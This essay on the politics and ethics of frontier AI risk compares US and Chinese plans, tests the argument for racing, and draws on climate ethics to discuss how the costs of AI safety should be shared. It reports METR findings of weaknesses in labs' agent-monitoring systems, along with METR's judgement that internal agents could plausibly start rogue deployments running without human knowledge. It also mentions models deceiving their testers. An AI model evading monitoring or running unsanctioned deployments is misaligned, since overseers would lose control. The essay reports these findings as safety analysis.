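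Safety is a smaller part of *America's AI Action Plan*. The government's web page for the plan lists 30 headings, about six of which concern dangers from advanced AI. In the full text, the White House acknowledges that engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposes research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems. It also wants government experts to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Because the United States leads in AI, the White House expects the dangers of American models to be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future".

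The administration added some oversight in 2026, all of it voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats this as a sharp change of policy. The order disclaims any power to require licences or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*.

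In September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

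### The Chinese plan

China published its own plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), at an annual AI conference in Shanghai in the same week of July 2025. The plan describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and names the United Nations as the main channel for governing it. Its safety section proposes timely risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, shared information about threats, and ways to trace how people use AI services. Another section encourages leading countries to help poorer ones build computing infrastructure and train staff. The plan addresses these proposals to everyone and does not commit any Chinese developer to a particular test or limit.

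China has since set up an institution to pursue these aims, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping announced on 17 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) reports that in the same speech he compared AI development to a symphony that no country should perform alone. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to approve the organisation's agreement, and that the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) promotes open-source AI as a way to spread the benefits.

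The American government argues that a powerful technology should be in American hands, while the Chinese government argues that no single country should control it. Each distrusts the other's argument. The White House lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies among its aims. In *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, published on the Chinese military's news site, Wang Daning (2026) interprets the American executive order of June as serving American dominance of AI. Wang argues that the order's system of "trusted partners" would spread American safety standards through a closed circle.

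### Anthropic's reasons for building frontier models

Anthropic has made the argument more explicitly than either government. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company gives several reasons why safety researchers need frontier models:

- Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
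- If future models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. At the time, it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

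Anthropic now sells some of the most capable models in the world. It calls its position "a calculated bet" in a later passage quoted by the forum commenter kouteiheika. The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Unlike the two governments, Anthropic presents the danger of AI as its main reason for taking part.

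### The argument in four premises

The same argument can be made for a country or a company.

1. Someone will build dangerous AI, whatever this developer does.
2. This developer is more careful than whoever would build it instead.
3. Its lead lowers the total risk instead of intensifying the race.
4. It will use the lead to make AI safer.
5. This developer therefore reduces the risk by building frontier models.

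The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

### Whether others would build it anyway

The first premise is hard to deny for a single company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would continue developing AI. The best open-weight model was also only about three months behind the leading closed models in early December 2026.

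This claim is weaker for the United States as a whole. American companies own at least 71% of the world's AI compute, and American export rules, which are meant to slow China down, cover many chips made abroad. If the government thinks those rules work, it can't also treat Chinese progress as outside its control.

The premise that others would continue if a leading state stopped is weakest when applied to the United States and China together. If either stopped alone, the other would continue. But if both stopped, few other countries would have the chips and expertise to replace them soon. The premise therefore gives each country reason to doubt the value of stopping alone, but not to reject an agreement to stop together.

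Even where the premise is true, it may not settle what someone should do. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who would pursue the work more enthusiastically. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked the importance of George himself being the one making the weapons.

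George's conscience may seem minor if his refusal would endanger the whole world. But if he takes the job, he is responsible for what he makes there, even if someone else would have made it. Similarly, a developer that is right to build a frontier model is still responsible for how it builds it.

### Who is more careful

Supporters of the American claim can point to the testing and research proposed in the US government's AI plan. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the plan's measures on interpretability, control and evaluation, and a researcher at the think tank IAPS praised its emphasis on secure and reliable military AI. American developers also face independent courts and a free press. China can reply that it has binding rules. Since 2023 it has required companies to complete a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, though the assessment largely concerns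 banned content.

Evidence about how developers behave is more useful than either government's plans, but there is little of it. In October 2026 METR reported on a pilot exercise in which it looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new ones, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated the fixes.

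METR (2026) described a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. A researcher spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring and security, and also found new weaknesses. Some have since been fixed, and none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together and concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

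These findings count against any claim that American developers have the danger under control. They can't show whether Chinese developers are more or less careful, because all four companies are American. The tests in which Kimi K3's safeguards failed to block work on cyberattacks are some evidence that American developers are more careful, but they cover only one model and one kind of danger. As with near misses, the companies whose weaknesses become public are often the ones that allow outside inspection.

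A government that makes this claim is also judging itself. If the United States and China each think their own developers are more careful than the other's, at least one of them is wrong. In a 1981 study, the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson asked drivers to compare themselves with the others taking part. Among the Americans, 88% considered themselves safer than the median driver, although at most half could be. Governments have even more reason than drivers to overrate themselves, since money and military power depend on the judgment.

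Inspectors from a third country could compare the two more fairly. However, a leading developer that fears theft has good reason to keep its models safer by limiting what outsiders see, which makes its claim to be the safest harder to check.

### Whether a lead calms the race

The best argument for the third premise comes from Armstrong and colleagues' model of racing teams, in which a team that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. A lead also gives early warning. If American testers discover that a new American model can attack power grids, grid operators have some time to prepare before a rival's model can do the same.

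Martin and Kelly, two American law professors, argue in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* that the plan intensifies the AI race. They are mainly concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

1. The plan seeks American dominance over the rest of the world, and China in particular, which encourages an arms race.
2. It promotes open-weight models, wide access to compute and exports of American technology, which give more developers the means to compete.
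3. It cuts regulation at home and resists it abroad, so developers compete with fewer constraints.
4. Someone is therefore more likely to create AGI before anyone is ready to contain it.

The argument about regulation has held up fairly well, since the federal measures announced in June and September 2026 are voluntary. It is harder to show that the plan caused the race, because the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and American companies were already competing fiercely with one another before the plan appeared. The plan may have intensified the race, but nobody can say by how much.

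Political scientists call the wider problem the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its rival can't be sure of its intentions and arms too, which leaves both less safe. Chinese officials cannot confirm that the United States wants its lead for the sake of safety, and the White House lists military advantage among the benefits of winning. Wang's article shows how easily even a voluntary safety test can look like a bid for power.

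The lead may also be too short to help much. Three months might be enough to repair a flaw in a model, but is unlikely to be enough to learn how to control superintelligence. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says his company does not yet have a plan for that.

### What the lead is for

To use a lead for safety, a developer has to give some of it up. For example, it might spend two months of a three-month lead on tests that its rival skips. Neither government's plan sets conditions under which its developers would have to slow down in this way.

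In 2023, Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control AI systems more capable than people. It wrote that nobody should then develop or deploy very advanced AI, and that its own role would be to gather evidence of the danger and warn others. A company with frontier models would be better placed to do this than a critic without them. Anthropic added that it should act as though this scenario might be true until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. That rule is difficult to reconcile with releasing one frontier model after another, unless the company thinks it has that evidence or that its models are still far from the dangerous level.

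Anthropic also hopes that competing on safety will lead its rivals to improve, which it calls a "race to the top". The blogger Dubach argues that this hope conflicts with what the company has become. Its first large funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, and a later one raised $3.5 billion. Investors expect a return on that money, so each round makes stopping harder. Anthropic gave up an advantage for safety when it held back Claude in 2022, but it had much less to lose then.

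### A risk nobody can observe

The earlier example of developers A and B shows how much the second and third premises matter. Each alone created a 4% risk of catastrophe, and together they created a 12% risk. If B is already building frontier models, A adds 8 percentage points of risk by joining.

Now suppose B is reckless and would create a 20% risk alone. If the risk with both developers is still 12%, A's joining lowers the risk by 8 points.

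| Risk if only B builds | Risk if A joins | Effect of A's joining |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 8 points higher |
| 8% | 12% | 4 points higher |
| 12% | 12% | no change |
| 20% | 12% | 8 points lower |

Whether A endangers the world or protects it depends on how much risk B would pose alone (the first column), which nobody can observe once A has joined. Inspectors could study B's models and safety tests, but they would learn only how B behaves with a rival. Without one, B might have slowed down and taken more care.

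A small change in A's estimate can reverse the conclusion. Suppose A's officials think the risk from B alone is either 4% or 20%. If they consider the two equally likely, the average is 12%, and joining makes no difference to the expected risk. If they put a 60% chance on the higher figure, the average is 13.6%, and joining lowers the risk by 1.6 points. At 40%, the average is 10.4%, and joining raises the risk by 1.6 points. Sensible officials could easily disagree by that much, and A's officials have an interest in believing the higher figure.

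The example also assumes that A's work makes B less dangerous. If B recklessly built the same model anyway, with its 20% risk, and A added a separate 4% risk, the total would be 23.2% (1 − 0.80 × 0.96). To bring it down to 12%, A would have to change B's behaviour or limit the damage B's model could do. For example, A might share safeguards that B adopts, or use its own AI to repair vulnerable software before B's model is ready.

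### Gas instead of coal

Gas exporters make a similar argument about climate change. A gas-fired power station emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a coal-fired one, so exporters say their gas reduces emissions by displacing coal.

Suppose burning a shipment of gas emits 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and generating the same electricity from coal would emit 100. If the gas replaces only coal, emissions fall by 50 tonnes. If half of the electricity replaces coal and the other half replaces wind power or meets new demand, the gas avoids 50 tonnes and emits 50, so total emissions stay the same. If less than half replaces coal, emissions rise. Methane leaks further weaken the case for exporting gas. Robert Howarth, a scientist at Cornell University, estimated in 2024 that liquefied gas exported from the United States has about a third more warming effect than coal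 over 20 years, although other researchers dispute his figures.

Economists can test the gas exporters' claim by comparing many countries that bought gas with others that did not. The leading AI states' claim cannot be tested this way, because there is only one AI race and no comparable world in which the United States stayed out of it.

If the claim were true, an accountant might have to give the careful developer a credit. For example, B alone might create a 20% risk, while A, the careful developer, adds 4 points if it enters first and removes 8 if it enters second. A's Shapley share is the average of these, minus 2 points, and B's is 14. But if each government thinks the other is the reckless one, each will assign itself minus 2 points and its rival 14.

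Canada made a similar request in climate negotiations. Before ratifying the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, it asked for a credit of about 70 million tonnes a year because it exported gas and hydroelectricity to the United States, where they could replace dirtier fuels. The other parties did not agree. National emissions accounts record what a country emits and don't subtract what others might have emitted without its exports.

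### The hiker and the cabin

If a country does lower the risk by building frontier models, it is right to build them, and nobody should blame it. But it may still owe something to the people it puts at risk.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in an unexpected blizzard. To survive, she breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture. Nearly everyone agrees that she is right to do this and that she should pay the owner afterwards. The example suggests that people can owe compensation for something they were justified in doing.

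An American court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A ship's crew kept the vessel tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves threw the ship against the dock, damaging the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

A developer could object that the hiker saved only herself, while the developer is protecting everyone. Another case supports this objection. During a fire in San Francisco in 1849, the city's chief official, John Geary, had a house blown up to stop the flames from spreading. The Supreme Court of California later held that he did not have to compensate the owner.

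A careful frontier developer resembles both Geary and the hiker. If it lowers the risk from 20% to 12%, it makes people everywhere safer, as Geary did for the rest of the city. But Geary did not profit from the explosion, and an AI developer expects to earn money while its government expects to gain power. The more a country gains from building AI, the more it resembles the hiker, and the stronger the case that it should pay.

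The hiker's justification also depends on whether she had a choice. She would be partly to blame if she had ignored a storm warning, or if she could have phoned for a rescue team instead of breaking in. A country is in a similar position if it helped start the race or never seriously tried to negotiate an end to it.

Martin and Kelly think a binding treaty could work if it covered only the most advanced AI. The leading states could begin negotiations among themselves and set up inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, though Martin and Kelly admit checking compliance would be far harder than it is for nuclear weapons. If such a treaty is achievable, a country can't claim that building dangerous AI was its only way to protect the world.

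A country that lowers the risk of AI catastrophe from 20% to 12% still has a duty to help reduce the remaining 12%, some of which comes from its own models. This duty applies even though no AI catastrophe has occurred. The hiker pays for damage she has already done, but a duty to prevent harm, like the housemate's duty to get rid of her gun, does not depend on damage.

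## Who should bear the costs of reducing AI risk

Some costs of reducing AI risk are direct expenses, such as inspectors' salaries. Others are lost gains, such as the income a developer gives up by holding back a model for testing. If governments never agree on how to divide these costs, each cost stays with whoever first incurs it.

| Cost | Example | Who bears it without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
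| Safety research | Finding out whether a model deceives its testers | Developers, charities and a few governments |
| Inspection | Checking what a data centre is training | The inspecting government and the company |
| Slower development | Holding back a finished model for six months of tests | The developer's investors and would-be customers |
| Preparation for disasters | Backup systems that let a hospital work without its network | Every government, including those with no AI industry |
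| Lost opportunities | A clinic going without a diagnostic model because a safety agreement restricts exports | People in the countries that can't get the technology |

Slower development could be the largest of these costs. If a technology that would raise incomes by 1% arrived a year late because of a safety rule, the United States would lose about $300 billion. Malawi, whose economy is worth less than $20 billion, would lose under $200 million, but its people might suffer more, because an extra dollar matters more to poorer people.

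A country's lost opportunities in AI are a cost of reducing risk only if efforts to reduce risk caused them. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites UN figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. Most of them would have none even if nobody worried about a catastrophe, because chips and reliable electricity are expensive. A country that could afford the chips but couldn't buy them because of a safety agreement would have a stronger claim to compensation.

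### Three principles and three countries

Malawi builds no frontier models, though some of its farmers get crop advice from a chatbot that runs on an American one. It would owe far less than the United States or China under each of the three cost-sharing principles, but for different reasons.

Under the contributor pays principle, the United States would pay the most and China the second most, whether accountants counted chips or models. Malawi would owe nothing for building AI, but it might owe something if people there misused a model and the government did not try to stop them.

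The beneficiary pays principle is harder to apply because so many people gain from AI, including developers who earn revenue, their customers, and a farmer in Malawi who gets free advice. Malawi owes a little if every gain counts, but it may owe nothing if the danger is subtracted, because Malawians face the same risk of extinction as Americans in return for much smaller benefits.

Many of the gains from AI are also still to come. Companies are spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, partly in the hope of future profits. A charge based on past profits would therefore raise too little now, when money for prevention would be most useful.

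Under the ability to pay principle, countries pay according to their wealth. Average income is roughly $90,000 a year in the United States, $14,000 in China and $600 in Malawi. Governments could charge every country the same percentage of its national income, or exempt the income people need for food, housing and school. Some proposals for dividing climate costs exempt the first $7,500 per person. With that exemption, Malawi would pay nothing and China's share would fall sharply.

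Governments could also use the principles in sequence. Simon Caney would charge contributors first and have the wealthy cover the rest. For AI, the rest might include the cost of reducing risk created by early researchers who had no reason to foresee a catastrophe, and by companies that have since gone bankrupt.

### Objections from climate ethics

Many of the people who burned the coal that contributed to today's warming are dead, so a contributor-pays rule charges people who did not burn it. The philosopher Henry Shue answers this objection by comparing a country to an estate. An heir can keep what a dead relative owned only after paying what the relative owed, and citizens of an industrial country have inherited both its factories and the damage it caused.

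Most of the executives, investors and engineers behind frontier AI models are alive, and their companies still exist, so the objection that many past carbon emitters are dead hardly applies to AI. The objection that early emitters did not know they were causing harm is also much weaker for AI, since the leading developers discussed the danger before they built their current models.

Other objections concern causation. In 2005 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined driving a petrol-hungry car on a Sunday just for fun. He argued that the drive causes no harm, because no flood or heatwave depends on it. A frontier developer can't use this excuse so easily, because there are few such developers and each may make a large difference. In the earlier example of A and B, either could remove 8 of the 12 percentage points of risk by stopping. Developers have a better excuse if each would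 build the same dangerous model, because one developer stopping alone would then change nothing.

Shue illustrates shared causes with four travellers who load their trunks onto a camel that, unknown to them, can carry only three. The camel collapses under the fourth trunk, but it would have carried that trunk easily without the others. Shue thinks all four should share the cost, although none did anything wrong. By the same reasoning, the first AI developer can't blame a race entirely on the second, even though there was no race until the second arrived.

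One objection to the beneficiary pays principle is that people may not have asked for the benefit. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that if someone throws books into your house, you don't owe money for them just because you enjoyed reading them. This objection is stronger for AI than for most products, because companies have added AI to search engines and phones without asking users. It does not apply to investors, who chose to put money into AI and expect a profit.

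Another objection to the beneficiary pays principle, used by Caney, concerns people who owe their existence to industrialisation. Without it, different couples would have met and had different children. A Londoner born in 1990 would probably never have existed, so it is odd to say that industrialisation made her better off than she would otherwise have been. The objection has little force for AI, because nearly everyone who profits from frontier models was born before they existed.

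The ability to pay principle can penalise prudence. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one invests its income while the other spends it. Thirty years later, the country that invested has to pay more for a problem that neither caused. The objection is stronger for AI. A rich country might stay out of frontier development because it considers the work too dangerous, and still have to pay for the risks that others took.

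Charging by compute can also penalise caution. Thorough testing uses compute, so a careful developer could owe more than a careless one. Governments could exempt compute used for safety work, but developers would then have a reason to classify as much of their work as possible as safety research.

### Whether the principles converge

Philosophers often treat the three principles as rivals. Shue argues that for climate change they mostly lead to the same practical conclusion.

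1. Countries that industrialised with coal and oil caused much of the warming.
2. Industrialisation made them rich. They kept most of the gains, while the damage spread around the world.
3. The same countries therefore rank high by contribution, by benefit and by ability to pay.
4. A country that ranks high on all three should start acting now, and can negotiate its final share later.

The United States is Shue's main example. He also gives two reasons to act that don't depend on any of the three principles. The first is that people doing harm should stop, without waiting to learn their fair share of the remedy. The second is that everyone who can help has a duty to preserve the conditions that human life depends on.

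The table tests whether the convergence holds for AI by dividing a bill between the United States and China alone. It uses the figures for compute, models and revenue from earlier sections, along with rough 2025 figures for income and population.

| Principle | Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor pays | Notable models released in 2025 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Contributor pays | AI compute located in the country | 88% | 12% |
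| Contributor pays | AI compute owned by its companies | 93% | 7% |
| Beneficiary pays | AI revenue of leading companies | 91% | 9% |
| Ability to pay | National income | 61% | 39% |
| Ability to pay | National income above $7,500 per person | 76% | 24% |

The United States owes more than China on every row, so all the principles lead to the same answer about which country should pay most, but the amounts differ. China would pay $0.7 billion of a $10 billion bill on one row and $3.9 billion on another. Two of the contributor-pays measures also differ more from each other than from some measures for other principles, so agreeing on a principle would not settle how much each country should pay.

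The convergence also has a different cause. Fossil fuels helped make the United States rich, but the country was already rich when it built frontier models, and its wealth paid for the chips. So the complaint that a country grew rich by endangering others fits past emissions better than it fits AI so far. It would fit AI better if AI earned the profits that investors expect.

AI did not create most of the world's wealth, so rich countries often contribute little to AI risk. Japan, Germany and Australia are rich and have all emitted a lot of carbon dioxide, but they build few or no frontier models. They would owe a great deal for AI safety under the ability-to-pay principle but very little under the contributor-pays principle. Governments therefore have to choose between the principles for these countries, a choice Shue hopes they can avoid for the largest emitters.

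Shue's advice to start before settling each country's share works for some measures. The United States could fund safety research, inspect its own developers and protect their models from theft without knowing what China will contribute. Slowing AI development alone is riskier than cutting emissions alone. A country that cuts its emissions nearly always reduces warming, but one that slows only its own developers may just let a less careful country take the lead. The United States and China would therefore have to agree on what each gives up before either could be confident that slowing down would help.

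The duty to preserve the conditions of human life may be stronger for AI than for climate change. Shue did not claim that warming was on course to cause extinction, while many AI researchers put the probability of extinction from AI at several per cent. But everyone able to help has this duty, so it gives little guidance on how to divide the costs.

### Safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can keep people from benefiting. A stable climate is a global example. Public goods are hard to pay for because everyone would rather someone else paid.

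Suppose a method for detecting deceptive models would cost $10 billion to develop and be worth $2 billion to each of 20 countries. Together they would gain $40 billion, but no country would fund the method on its own. If it were worth $15 billion to the United States, the US would have reason to pay the whole cost itself, even though the others would benefit for free.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this idea to AI. The group, led by researchers at Oxford, includes specialists from Britain, China and the United States. They write that "most risks may originate from a handful of countries", while the consequences affect everyone. They list four possible advantages of treating safety as a public good. It gives governments a reason to cooperate. It supports the case for public spending by showing why markets alone would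 provide too little safety. It suggests institutions and ways to fund them, based on experience with climate change and public health. It also draws attention to powerful states that might provide safety in their own interest whatever others contribute, as the United States would in the $15 billion example.

Blomquist and colleagues warn that treating AI safety as a good for everyone could dilute accountability by making it seem like everyone's responsibility. At present, people often regard it as the responsibility of leading developers and states, which gives them a clear moral reason to act. The researchers point to similar criticism of climate agreements for imposing uniform duties to deal with a problem that countries had created unequally.

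Calling safety a public good doesn't settle who should pay for it. A clean river is a public good for the towns along it, but a tannery upstream should still buy its own filter. It makes the waste, so it has a duty to stop polluting, regardless of who benefits from clean water. Similarly, a developer should pay to contain its own dangerous models, even though people in Malawi benefit when it does. The public good argument is more useful for costs that no one developer has a clear duty to bear, such as basic research.

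Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three ways of providing public goods, without recommending particular policies. Each way suggests a different division of costs.

- Some goods depend on everyone's combined effort. Countries might develop common safety standards this way, and could share the cost according to contribution or wealth.
- Others depend on the weakest link, as disease control does when an outbreak in one country can spread to the rest. Rich countries might then pay for monitoring in poor ones.
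- Some need a single breakthrough that everyone can use, such as a reliable way to prove that a system is safe. Here it makes sense to fund the best-equipped researchers, wherever they are.

The best argument for giving every country duties is that a failure in any one of them could endanger the rest. Suppose each of 190 countries has an independent 0.1% chance every year of letting a dangerous model escape. The chance that at least one model escapes somewhere is then about 17% a year, even though each country looks safe on its own. A country can add to this risk without a large AI industry, since about 35 H100s can hold the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

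Accepting this argument need not dilute the leaders' accountability, because a country can have a duty to act without a duty to pay. Malawi, for example, could have a duty to let inspectors into any data centre on its territory, while the United States and China paid the inspectors. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities can work this way.

Climate agreements often set weaker targets for poorer countries. Doing the same for AI would be dangerous because developers could move to wherever the safety rules were weakest, which Blomquist and colleagues call regulatory flight. It would be better to apply the same minimum safety rules everywhere and vary only how much each country pays. Governments could limit the rules to the most dangerous models, so that the rules wouldn't burden projects such as a chatbot for farmers.

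Blomquist and colleagues also explain that sharing safety research can be risky, because learning how a model works inside may help someone make it more powerful as well as helping its developer make it safer. Incident response plans, tests for dangerous behaviour and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from work on capabilities, so an international fund could start with those. It would still have to watch for "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as advances in safety.

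### Charging companies after a disaster

A government could also charge companies directly. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) takes Vermont's Climate Superfund Act as a model. The law makes companies strictly liable if they are responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions over a set period. Vermont works out what climate change has cost the state, including damage from events such as the floods of July 2023, and bills each company for its share. The state can spend the money on repairs and on preparing for future disasters.

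Under Frazier's version for AI, a state that spent public money recovering from a wave of cyberattacks could charge part of the cost to the developers whose models contributed. Large companies that replaced workers with AI very quickly could pay towards retraining and support for families. Frazier compares developers to carmakers, which pay when a defect in the car injures someone but not when the driver alone caused the accident.

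Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than some people expect, because a few companies build most of the leading models. But a company's size does not show how much of the harm it caused. Suppose Vermont spends $40 million recovering from attacks and divides the bill between two companies by number of users. A company with 90 million users and good safeguards would pay $36 million. A company with 10 million users would pay $4 million, even if its model wrote most of the malicious code. Vermont can divide climate costs by counting tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Frazier accepts that the AI fund depends on finding a fair and accurate way to assign shares.

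If a state created an AI fund before a disaster, the fund would have one legal advantage over Vermont's, because developers would know in advance that they might have to pay. Oil companies can object that Vermont is charging them for emissions that were legal at the time, and the US Justice Department sued to block Vermont's law in 2025. An AI fund would be much less useful to Malawi, which has little power to make an American or Chinese company pay.

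A disaster might also cost more than the responsible company is worth. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier companies cover the difference, as American insurers do through state funds when one of them fails. Each would pay in proportion to the risk it poses, which regulators might estimate from its compute, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

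For example, suppose a company worth $400 billion causes $1 trillion of damage.

- The company pays $400 billion and goes bankrupt.
- The remaining bill is $600 billion.
- Three other companies have risk scores of 50, 30 and 20. They pay $300 billion, $180 billion and $120 billion.

Each company would then have a strong reason to watch its rivals. Friedman hopes they would share safety tools, agree on common precautions and insure one another, provided they all met certain standards. Unlike Weil's proposal to charge for near misses, this would raise money only after a catastrophe.

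One objection is that companies might take more risks if they expected rivals to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge the others only after the responsible company has spent everything it can. He also considers charging them earlier, because bankrupting the company might destroy valuable safety work or transfer its staff and technology to less careful owners. The responsible company could then repay the money over time, as a loan.

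The risk scores are a bigger weakness. If regulators used only compute, model size and revenue, a developer could lower its score and pay less only by being smaller, not by taking more care. The scores would have to include evidence about safeguards, which is much harder to compare. Such an American law would also have trouble reaching Chinese companies, so China would need a similar law or the two governments would have to run a joint scheme. Even the whole industry might be unable to pay for the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

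### Sharing the benefits of AI

Benefit sharing does not depend on a disaster. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider benefits. They describe three forms:

- sharing what developers need to build AI, such as chips, data and skilled staff
- giving people access to finished models
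- transferring money, for example from AI companies' profits or tax revenue

Some supporters of sharing AI's benefits want to reduce poverty, and others want poorer countries to be able to shape the technology themselves. A leading AI state might also share benefits to gain allies or customers. Dennis and colleagues note that access could depend on following safety rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a similar bargain, in which most countries give up nuclear weapons and can get help with peaceful nuclear energy.

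Benefit sharing is best suited to compensating countries for lost opportunities, not for the danger itself. Giving Malawi a share of OpenAI's profits would not reduce the risk from OpenAI's models. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could even increase risk by spreading dangerous capabilities or intensifying competition between developers. Countries that received a share of AI profits would also have less reason to support slowing development.

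Dennis and colleagues raise other problems: markets may spread AI quickly without help, leading states may refuse to share anything valuable, and powerful countries could threaten to withdraw access to get their way. They suggest starting with low-risk measures such as basic digital infrastructure and AI tools for development.

| Scheme | Who pays | What triggers payment | Must anyone know a country's share of the risk? |
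|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier's AI fund | Developers and large companies that adopt AI | A state spends money recovering from harm linked to AI | No, but the state needs each company's share of the harm |
| Friedman's joint liability | The responsible company, then other frontier companies | Damage exceeds what the responsible company can pay | No, but regulators need a risk score for each company |
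| Benefit sharing | Leading AI states and companies | An agreement, with no harm required | No |

A levy could pay for inspections and safety research before a disaster, which none of these schemes is designed to do. For example, a 1% levy on AI infrastructure would raise nearly $10 billion a year at current spending. Governments wouldn't have to calculate national shares, because each company would pay according to what it spent.

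The levy would still be as high for a system that ranks advertisements as for a dangerous frontier model if both used the same amount of equipment. Companies would also pass some of the cost on to their customers, including those in poor countries. A fee on large training runs, like the one Trout proposes, would target the danger more closely but would depend on experts' estimates of risk.

### Differentiated responsibilities at the UN

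Developing countries have asked the UN to recognise differentiated responsibilities for digital technology. On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a text on internet access and digital development by consensus, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) records that India regretted the absence of common but differentiated responsibilities from the text, and called the omission "a dangerous precedent" that it would oppose in future. Iraq made the same complaint on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of most developing countries. Both were concerned about unequal resources and access to technology, and neither asked for the principle to apply to AI catastrophe risk.

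The group did not use the phrase in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which it delivered a month later, in January, at a planning meeting for the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It asked for money and technology, "in particular from developed to developing countries". This divides countries in much the same way as the climate principle, but the group based its request on development and did not mention who created the risk.

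By July the group was asking for less. At the Dialogue's meeting in Geneva, Uruguay delivered another G77 *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" and supported voluntary financing. The Dialogue could not have imposed payments anyway. Camelli and de Mooij note that it does not negotiate treaties and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. They suggest a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme to help countries access compute, data and skills.

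The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for rules that help everyone share AI's benefits. Two coalitions of civil society organisations went further and asked for common but differentiated responsibilities to guide international cooperation on AI. CADE, a civil society project, reports that one coalition has 45 member organisations and the other has 26. Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that the coalitions want global support for locally led AI in developing countries.

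Governments expressed a wider range of views at the General Assembly in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Pakistan's foreign minister, who took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia". The Democratic Republic of the Congo supported a proposed fund to help countries build AI skills and institutions. None of the passages quoted in the paper invokes differentiated responsibilities, though a government may have done so elsewhere.

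A summit on AI safety in Barbados in November covered both the risks of AI and access to it. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and the summit asked governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. In Xinhua's account, the appeal did not assign shares of this investment to particular countries.

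Granting most of these requests would help developing countries use and build AI, but would fund inspections or safety research only indirectly. A government that wants more AI has reason to be careful about invoking a principle that charges countries for building it. India, for example, told the General Assembly in September that every nation has a right to develop its own models.

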